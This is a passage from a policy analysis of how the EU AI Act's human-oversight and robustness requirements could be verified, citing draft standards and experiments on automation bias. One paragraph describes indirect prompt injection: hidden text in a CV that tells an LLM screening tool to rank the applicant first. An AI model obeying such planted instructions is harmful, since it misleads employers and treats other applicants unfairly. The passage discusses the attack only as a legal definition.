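The chapter ends with a clause on acceptance criteria, where a pass mark would appear. The clause shares a page with the clauses on red-team testing and the start of the chapter on documentation. That leaves enough room to tell providers to set their criteria in advance, which Article 9(8) of the Act already requires, but probably not enough to set thresholds for five kinds of attack on every kind of high-risk system.

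The introduction to the draft also weakens the promise of objectivity. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is reasonable because defences against some attacks are immature and a rigid list would soon be wrong. But assessors then have to judge how convincing each justification is, and they will differ. The drafters also state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that they aim for an "appropriate" level, which repeats the term in Article 15 that needed explaining.

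The definitions help a little more. The Act leaves open whether a job applicant who hides text in her CV counts as an attacker. CEN-CENELEC's draft includes "indirect prompt injection", in which someone embeds instructions in data that an AI system will later process. If the CV tool runs on a language model and the hidden text tells it to rank her first, what she did fits that description well. Lawyers would still have to decide whether she is also one of the "malicious third parties" in the draft's definition of cybersecurity. The definition of an adversarial example refers to a "small perturbation" of an expected input but gives no figure for "small".

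The standard on resistance to accidents is further behind than the one on resistance to attack. In February 2026, ETUC reported that a draft on accuracy and robustness, then Part 2 of the same series as the oversight draft, was almost ready to go to the Commission before its public enquiry. The committee then rearranged the series. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from the Serbian standards institute ISS, shows that in March Part 3 covered both transparency and human oversight. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part and robustness was not listed, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Robustness returned on 4 August as a new project, Part 5 (prEN 18229-5), for which DIN lists a start date but no draft.

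It is odd that Article 15(4), on faults, is the provision left without a public draft. Errors, faults and noisy inputs are easier to test for than a clever opponent's attacks, because nobody chooses them to defeat the test. Engineers can also draw on international standards, including a series on the robustness of neural networks whose part on statistical methods was in its final ballot in the spring of 2026.

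### A map from the law to the checks

Assessment researchers have tried to work out what an assessor would do while the committees are still drafting the standards. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, who work at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, published such a scheme in December 2025 in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They worry that companies and member states will turn the same legal duty into very different checks.

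They began with the seven requirements of the 2019 Guidelines, which they used as headings rather than as a source of duties, and added four from the Act: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They broke these eleven headings into 48 smaller requirements. For each one, they searched existing standards, audit manuals and data protection law for a way to check it, and turned to the scientific literature where those were not specific enough. They found 66 methods, labelled each as a control or a test, and recorded whether it applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

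Counting the labels in their tables gives the following result:

| Heading | Methods | Of which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 5 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 3 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
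| Risk management | 9 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| All | 66 | 13 |

All seven methods for oversight are controls. They include confirming that an operator can take over at any time, assessing whether operators can supervise the system, and ensuring that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements. None mentions automation bias, and three concern the autonomy of users, such as their ability to switch the AI off, which Article 14 doesn't cover.

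For robustness, five of the seven are tests: stress testing, detecting drift in the data, deliberately breaking components to see how the system performs, red-teaming, and checking calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The labels don't show that robustness is testable and oversight is not. Buscemi and colleagues classify a check that data is encrypted as a test and a check that an operator can take over as a control, though an assessor could try out either. The descriptions of the five robustness tests are also weaker than the label suggests, since only the one for calibration concerns how well the system did. For red-teaming, the assessor has to examine "whether adversarial testing is conducted", and for stress testing, whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads.

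The gap probably reflects the sources. Audit manuals and management standards are mostly about processes, and several of the methods come from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. ETUC notes that nobody intends to harmonise this standard under the Act. Engineers have long tested software under stress, so tests already existed for the robustness table. Oversight is also harder to test. A developer can test a model by itself in a laboratory, but a test of oversight needs people, a realistic workload and a way to know which outputs are wrong.

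The scheme's one case study is a system that Scania, the Swedish lorry maker, is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. It monitors traffic between a vehicle's electronic components and flags patterns that look like intrusions. For human oversight, engineers can override its decisions and relabel its data during development, and safety engineers check its outputs before using them in final decisions. For robustness, the developers ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with artificial intrusions, including manipulated clock signals. When the system's confidence is low, it raises an alert that a person has to verify.

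These are sensible things to do, and the case shows that an assessor can fill in the scheme for a real product. But the case contains no pass marks or results. The entry on validation says developers should report the detection rate and the delay under heavy traffic, among other things, but gives no figures for them. Several other entries are instructions for future work. The case also doesn't settle who would verify an alert in a moving lorry, or whether that person would have time, which the "reaction timeframe" clause in the oversight draft should require a provider to work out.

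Buscemi and colleagues would probably not see the lack of thresholds as a problem, because they offer the scheme as a shared vocabulary and expressly allow for other ways of breaking down the law. A common list of checks should make assessments easier to compare. But only one team has applied the scheme, to one case, so there is no evidence yet on whether two teams would reach the same verdict.

### Spain's forced errors

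Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has described the kind of oversight test that the Luxembourg and Swedish scheme lacks. Its guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) grew out of Spain's pilot "sandbox", a programme in which companies and authorities try out the rules together. The guide is not binding, and the agency offers it as a stopgap until harmonised standards arrive.

Its most interesting proposal is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs in a test environment with realistic cases. The deployer switches it on before launch, and again during training, and analyses how the overseers respond. In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose after abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, a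 system for awarding public aid suggests an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice the mismatch.

This is a real test of the overseer, because a bad arrangement could fail it, but AESIA does not require anyone to pass. Its guide says that a system "may" include the mode, and it sets no minimum share of errors that the doctor or official must find. Of the 32 documents the guide lists that providers and deployers can draw up, only one concerns forced errors, and it is a manual describing the function. None of the documents is a record of how many errors the overseers caught.

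AESIA keeps the mode out of live use because a planted error could become a real one. The precaution makes sense, but an overseer who knows she is being tested will probably check more carefully than she would during ordinary work.

The guide and the draft standard also differ on retrospective review. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, and it advises against relying on review afterwards. The draft standard includes retrospective review among its categories of oversight measure. Until a final standard settles the matter, an assessor using the draft might accept a CV tool whose recruiters review rejections only afterwards, but one using the guide might not.

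### The record so far

Of these standards, only EN 18286, on quality management, has reached the Official Journal. Its draft failed the public enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC reports that too few national members voted in favour, both by number and when weighted by population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London in March for disputes over how to resolve them.

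The standard then moved quickly. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. Supporters can fairly point out that several hundred objections a month did not stop the national bodies from agreeing. But the standard covers quality management, for which companies have used an international standard, ISO 9001, for decades, and there is no such model for a limit on how many errors an overseer may miss.

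In CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the two bodies present the standard as "a fundamental step towards regulatory compliance" and as part of a broader suite. The second description is important, because the 2025 draft equates quality with compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. A provider can set up procedures for meeting Articles 14 and 15, and an assessor can check those procedures, but what counts as enough oversight or enough robustness has to come from the rest of the suite. Leaving aside logging, the main parts stand as follows:

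| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Comment period to 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project since August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |
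| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft of May 2026, sent out for comment |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |

These changes have already made some of the guidance out of date. AESIA refers readers to prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, but that part now covers only logging.

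EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about eight and a half months after its enquiry closed. At the same pace, the oversight standard would arrive in June 2027, about five months before the duties for listed uses such as hiring begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The robustness standard's enquiry would have to close by mid-March 2027 for that standard to arrive by then. If the standard comes later, providers of CV tools will have to choose their own robustness tests and pass marks.

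## The view that only measured results count

A third group of researchers thinks that assessors can verify the Act's requirements, but only by measuring how people and systems behave in the setting where they will work. Even if the robustness standard arrives on time, it would not satisfy these researchers if assessors could apply it just by reading documents. A training certificate is at most a reason to expect that a recruiter will catch a CV tool's mistakes, and someone still has to check whether she does.

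### From checklist to experiment

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests for Article 14 to fall on a range from simple checklists to full experiments. They think documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity are easier to assess, because standards can set quality thresholds for them.

Methods for verifying human oversight range from checklists to empirical tests. With a checklist, an assessor confirms statements taken almost directly from Article 14, such as that the overseer has been warned about automation bias and that there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers supervise the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. An experiment can also compare designs, for instance by having recruiters use a system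 that ranks candidates and giving only half of them an explanation with each ranking.

A checklist can pass useless oversight because every item on it can be true of a recruiter who approves whatever the tool proposes. Assessors could add items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, but this doesn't solve the problem, and the list has no natural end. Each item is also only a guess about what makes people notice errors until somebody tests it. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

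Experiments need staff who can design and interpret studies of people, and one study seldom settles a question. Its results may not apply to other tasks, since staying alert for hours in an autonomous vehicle differs from making an ethical judgement about a loan. Langer and colleagues think general rules may have to be based on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But the recruiter who approves everything clearly passes the checklist, so no experiment would be run. The severity of the possible harm would be a better reason to run one.

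*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece published in The Parliament Magazine before the Act's adoption, calls for randomised controlled trials as part of conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale. Such trials randomly assign participants to different working arrangements. The piece argues that if oversight can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. The final Act doesn't require such trials.

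### What to measure

Counting the errors an overseer catches is not enough to show how well oversight works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer can err by missing a bad output or rejecting a good one.

Suppose a CV tool misjudges 100 of 2,000 applicants, and an overseer corrects 70 of those mistakes. If she also overturns 5% of the 1,900 correct judgements, she leaves 30 old mistakes and adds 95 new ones, so the company ends up with 125 mistakes instead of 100. Her oversight could still be worthwhile if the new mistakes only lead to some unnecessary interviews and the ones she corrected would have shut out good candidates. But a company that reported only the 70% correction rate would hide the increase in total mistakes.

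A detection rate also doesn't explain why an overseer failed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An assessor can find these by trying each control, as with the draft standard's clauses on intervention. The overseer also needs enough time to act. A warning 0.2 seconds before a collision is too late for any driver to use, but according to The Parliament Magazine, that is all the warning a self-driving car gave its driver before it hit a pedestrian in a fatal accident in 2018.

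Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. A written exam can show that a recruiter remembers the tool's limitations, but planted errors show whether she recognises them in an actual CV. The assessor should also check what the recruiter can see, because a recruiter who sees only a score can't tell that the tool misread a date. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions interpreting the system's output but not understanding its input.

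An overseer has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Evidence of self-control therefore has to come from a realistic shift, with similar errors planted early and late. Even a short shift can be too long. In the 2018 accident, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes.

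Fitting intentions are the hardest to show. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrules the system when it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary case is a manager who must correct unfairness but also has orders to invite only the candidates who look best. A single decision rarely proves what someone intended, but a breakdown of overrides by ethnic group could reveal a pattern. An assessor could also find out whether staff have to file a report each time they override the system, which might discourage overrides. The Act regulates actions, so it has little that corresponds to this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, and accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions. More satisfying work could make good intentions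 more likely.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts. Their conditions therefore help an assessor decide what to examine, but not where to set the pass mark.

### In the decision or over it

The right evidence also depends on the overseer's place in the process. The 2019 Guidelines distinguished humans "in" and "on" the loop, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) redefines these terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without her, as when a recruiter must approve every rejection. She is on the loop if the system decides by default and she can stop or change the result, as when a recruiter watches a dashboard while the tool sends out rejections.

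Baum and Laux define oversight as a role over the decision, for which the person must be prepared and able to intervene. They distinguish this from being a gate, a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect, because a recruiter who clicks "approve" without reading is not overseeing anything. The EU's data protection rule on "solely" automated decisions seems to call for a gate. Their definition doesn't fit the AI Act perfectly either, since it would class the two people who must confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5) as gates.

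The distinction affects measurement because a person who supervises decisions may leave no record when she doesn't intervene. If a log shows no interventions for a month, she may have checked everything and found no fault, or she may have stopped looking. The most direct way to find out is to plant known errors and see whether she catches them.

The person who runs a process is often also supposed to supervise it. A recruiter who has both roles in shortlisting, for example, may lack the necessary distance. In such cases Baum and Laux recommend an independent second overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions.

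### Proof before use

The strongest case for demanding evidence in advance is Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful".

Green argues that these policies assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, but most of the research suggests that they are bad at this. This is partly because the task is hard. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green considers checking predictions harder than making them.

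Green argues that the policies also do harm, because they make a bad algorithm seem safe to adopt and provide someone to blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Such blame is often unfair if, as Sterz and colleagues hold, moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. People seem to share this intuition. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

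Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that agencies must presume oversight ineffective until they have evidence that it works. Developers would run quick laboratory experiments with laypeople, then test the algorithm with the practitioners who would use it. The agency would have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it. Green would still ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, because good oversight would only make an unjust system look more legitimate.

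The AI Act requires testing before sale, but it doesn't presume that oversight fails or make providers seek public approval. Green's claim about human abilities is too broad, since he cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But that exception strengthens the case for his remedy, because if oversight works in some places and fails in others, an agency needs to know whether its own oversight works.

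### Designing for distrust

Competent overseers may still have bad incentives. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute has argued that institutions should therefore build distrust of overseers into the design of their jobs. He takes the idea from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and divided powers make a government more trustworthy because they are designed for the possibility that officials are incompetent or corrupt.

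Laux derives six principles for AI oversight: justification, limited terms, collective decisions, limits on each institution's power, accountability through appeals and courts, and transparency. Limited terms, for example, would stop an auditor from going easy on a company to win its next contract, but a new auditor knows less about the company's systems.

Laux thinks the two reviewers required for biometric matches are too few if the aim is to pool their judgement, and that a third would help. But two can be enough to prevent false matches. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. In practice they look at the same two similar faces, so their mistakes will probably overlap.

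Laux favours experiments for justifying an oversight arrangement, and wants standards to require companies to disclose how well their overseers perform. But he thought that reading a duty to run such experiments into the Commission's 2021 proposal would go too far. The testing duty in Article 9 of the final Act makes this reading easier to defend, but the article doesn't mention experiments with overseers.

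### Cost, fairness and retesting

Langer and colleagues don't estimate the cost of an oversight test, but a rough calculation shows why it might worry a small firm. Suppose a recruiter catches 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 79% to 96%. If one CV in 20 contains an error, she has to read 1,000 CVs to see 50 errors, which takes 25 hours at 40 CVs an hour. The firm could plant errors in more of the CVs, but that would probably make her more alert than she is in her normal work.

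A provider could spread the cost over all its customers if results carried over from one workplace to another, but it is uncertain whether they do. Vague rules may also deter small firms from using AI at all if the firms can't tell whether they comply. Filling in paperwork can reveal some faults cheaply. When Gaube and colleagues completed a template describing the oversight of a hiring system, they noticed that its two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

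Fairness is a deeper problem, because a test with planted errors needs agreement on what an error is. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants treats equally qualified people alike, but it selects men at a higher rate. If it shortlists 40 of each, the rates are equal, but at least ten qualified men miss out and at least ten unqualified women get through. The definition of fairness determines whether an overseer who replaces the first shortlist with the second has corrected an error or made one.

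Testers can still use cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name but get different scores because of it, though this would cover only one kind of discrimination. A recruiter who reads one CV at a time also can't see a bias that shows up only across thousands of applicants. Measurement is therefore much more convincing for a misread date or a wrong insulin dose than for fairness as a whole.

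Test results also go out of date because providers update their models, staff leave, and overseers who rely on a tool may lose the skills they need to check it. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, a later version of the paper by Langer and colleagues, still lists when to test again as an unsolved problem. Green suggests tracking overrides after adoption. But if the share of rankings that recruiters override falls from 8% to 2%, the tool may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped checking. Such a change is a good reason to test again, but it can't replace the test.

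### The facts in dispute

Several disagreements between the sceptics, the supporters of standards and the advocates of measurement are about facts. If overseers with good training and a good interface reliably catch errors, an assessor can check the training and the interface and skip the experiment. If overseers who pass the same checklist perform very differently, somebody has to measure their performance. If overseers fail to catch errors under almost every arrangement, tests will work well enough, but many systems will fail those tests.

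If findings hold across workplaces, standards bodies could turn them into fixed limits, such as a maximum number of CVs per hour, and supporters of standards and advocates of measurement would have little left to argue about.

The main uncertainty about robustness is whether a system that resists the attacks in a test will also resist untested ones. For accountability, it is whether records can show what an overseer saw and did. The sceptics' case depends most on who sets the pass mark, because a company that sets its own can pass an experiment as easily as a checklist.

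## Whether overseers catch errors in controlled tests

Researchers can decide in advance which AI outputs will be wrong and then count how many of them people catch. Such experiments with radiologists, recruiters and paid volunteers have produced very different results. The count alone doesn't explain the differences, because it depends on both an overseer's skill at spotting errors and their willingness to override the AI.

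### Separating skill from willingness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a weapon in an X-ray image. It starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that she overrides. Two further numbers follow from them:

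- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, higher rates are positive and lower rates are negative. An overseer who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, so her overrides are no better than chance. The criterion c describes how much evidence she wants before she overrides, and is positive if she is reluctant and negative if she overrides readily.

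For example, if a CV tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, a recruiter with H = 0.6 and F = 0.1 catches 30 errors, misses 20, and overrides 95 of the 950 correct outputs. Since z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) about −1.28, her d′ is about 1.5 and her criterion about 0.5. She is clearly better than chance and somewhat reluctant to override, yet the company ends up with 115 errors (the 20 she missed and the 95 she introduced) instead of 50.

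Even if the recruiter overrode less often and used the best criterion for when to step in, her oversight would barely reduce errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for that criterion, which depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful, a recruiter with this d′ should override so rarely that she catches about six of the 50 errors and overturns about three right outputs. That leaves about 47 errors, including the three she introduced. To do much better she would need a higher d′.

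The two mistakes are rarely equally bad, though. Her actual behaviour is better than having no overseer if a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrong override (95 divided by 30), and it is close to the best she can do if a missed error is about nine times as bad.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

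| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two, counting a correct rating after a wrong suggestion as a hit and an incorrect rating after a right suggestion as a false alarm. This understates how often radiologists noticed a problem, because someone who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong rating is counted as missing the error. Even so, the inexperienced radiologists changed right suggestions to wrong ratings about as often as they corrected wrong suggestions.

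*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says the experiment has strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated. The experiment also compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion.

A smaller experiment also suggests that less experienced readers are more easily misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, once with AI annotations and once without. Where the AI flagged something that was not an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number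 fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

These results give some support to inspecting qualifications instead of running tests, since experience is easy to check on paper. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so an assessor who had seen only their CVs would have overestimated their accuracy.

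Overseers can also notice an AI's error and still follow the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents scored breast images and separately chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the resident scored the image correctly, the resident still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents gave a wrong score but chose the right management in 4.3% of evaluations. A test that only asked overseers to mark the errors they saw would therefore overstate how well they act on those errors.

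### Recruiters and lenders

Discrimination is harder to count than wrong ratings. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, studied it in an experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

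Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

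Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were equally likely to follow either system.

Participants didn't follow either AI's advice closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The discriminatory advice still changed the outcome, because small effects on individual decisions add up over thousands of decisions.

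Planted errors would not have revealed this bias, because no single choice was clearly wrong. It showed up only in a comparison of three groups that each made more than 5,500 choices. One recruiter's 12 choices would have been too few to show it, and a small firm might not make 5,500 hiring decisions in a decade.

The setting was artificial, and participants in follow-up sessions questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and whether an AI could rate an interview. In interviews with 13 of them, participants also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

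### When a person improves on the machine

These experiments focus on bad advice. An overseer's value also depends on how she uses good advice, and there is much more evidence on the combined effect of her responses to both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to the arrangement intended by Article 14.

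The differences are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), but better than both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46).

One experiment they cite used the same design for three tasks, two of which illustrate the split. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

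That fits Green's doubts about asking staff to check an algorithm that outperforms them. It also suggests that an assessor could start by measuring how well the overseers do the task without the system. If they do much worse than the system, the assessor has good reason to doubt that they will improve its decisions. A poor result would be only a warning sign, because findings varied greatly between experiments and because average performance is weak evidence of whether overseers catch the few errors that would do serious harm.

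The pattern has so far held with more capable AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35), though the second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work. That is promising for productivity, but an overseer who does a separate part of the task is no longer checking the AI's part.

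The averages also don't show whether people trust AI too much or too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) looked at this in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When people had reached a different answer from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

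The 80% rejection rate overstates how well people oversaw the AI, because it covers only the cases in which they already disagreed with it. In nearly half of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had independently made the same mistake and so had no reason to object. Berger and colleagues' figures imply that people caught roughly 45% of all the AI's errors and overrode roughly 18% of its right answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. This matches the rough figure for very experienced radiologists, although the tasks and people were very different.

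Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but needed a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, it did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The procedure therefore reduces wrong decisions overall but lets more of the AI's errors through. Article 14's aim of minimising risks doesn't quite settle which procedure is better, since wrong decisions can harm people whoever makes them.

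People can also improve on the performance of a machine that is already fairly accurate. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students searched images of baggage for knives, guns and scissors with the help of an automatic alarm. With a simple "danger" or "safe" message, their sensitivity (d′) was about 70% higher than the machine's own when the machine was right 70% of the time, and 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time. With a four-level message that showed the machine's confidence, they did worse than the most reliable machine did alone. The experiment had only 18 participants, and Zhou excluded one more because his accuracy fell below the machine's, which biases the comparison in the students' favour. The result still suggests that giving overseers more information can make them perform worse.

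### Explanations and warnings

Under Article 14, providers are supposed to help overseers interpret outputs, and many would do so by adding explanations. The evidence that explanations help people catch errors is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the analysis was exploratory, and people can gain from explanations by accepting more good advice, without catching more errors. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe their own experiment, in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

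*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) offers a possible reason. The study gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some saw the recommendation with an explanation, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. A "hit" in this study means finding a theme that is present, not catching an AI error.

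The type of help had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation (0.34 on the criterion scale, against 0.19 for a bare recommendation). People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no help, but took about 49 seconds per case, against 29 for people who saw a bare recommendation. An assessor who compared only accuracy would miss that these designs lead to different kinds of mistakes. For example, someone searching for a suspect would make more false accusations with the recommendations.

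There is less evidence on warnings. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the researchers told the professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

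Both warnings were about the system, however, while Article 14 is about the overseer's tendency to over-rely on it. A direct test would warn half of a group of recruiters about automation bias, leave the other half alone and compare their d′. Warnings look weak, but without that comparison we can't conclude that awareness training has failed.

A warning could change behaviour without improving oversight. If a course makes the recruiter in the worked example more suspicious but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, her criterion might fall from 0.5 to zero while her d′ stays at 1.5. She would then catch 39 errors instead of 30, but she would also override 210 right outputs instead of 95. This would look like an improvement in a before-and-after test that counted only caught errors.

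### A duty to enable awareness

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it doesn't clearly require more. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says that this seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that the legislative history barely explains why it names only this one. The choice seems odd given the Joint Research Centre's results, in which people relied on the AI too little.

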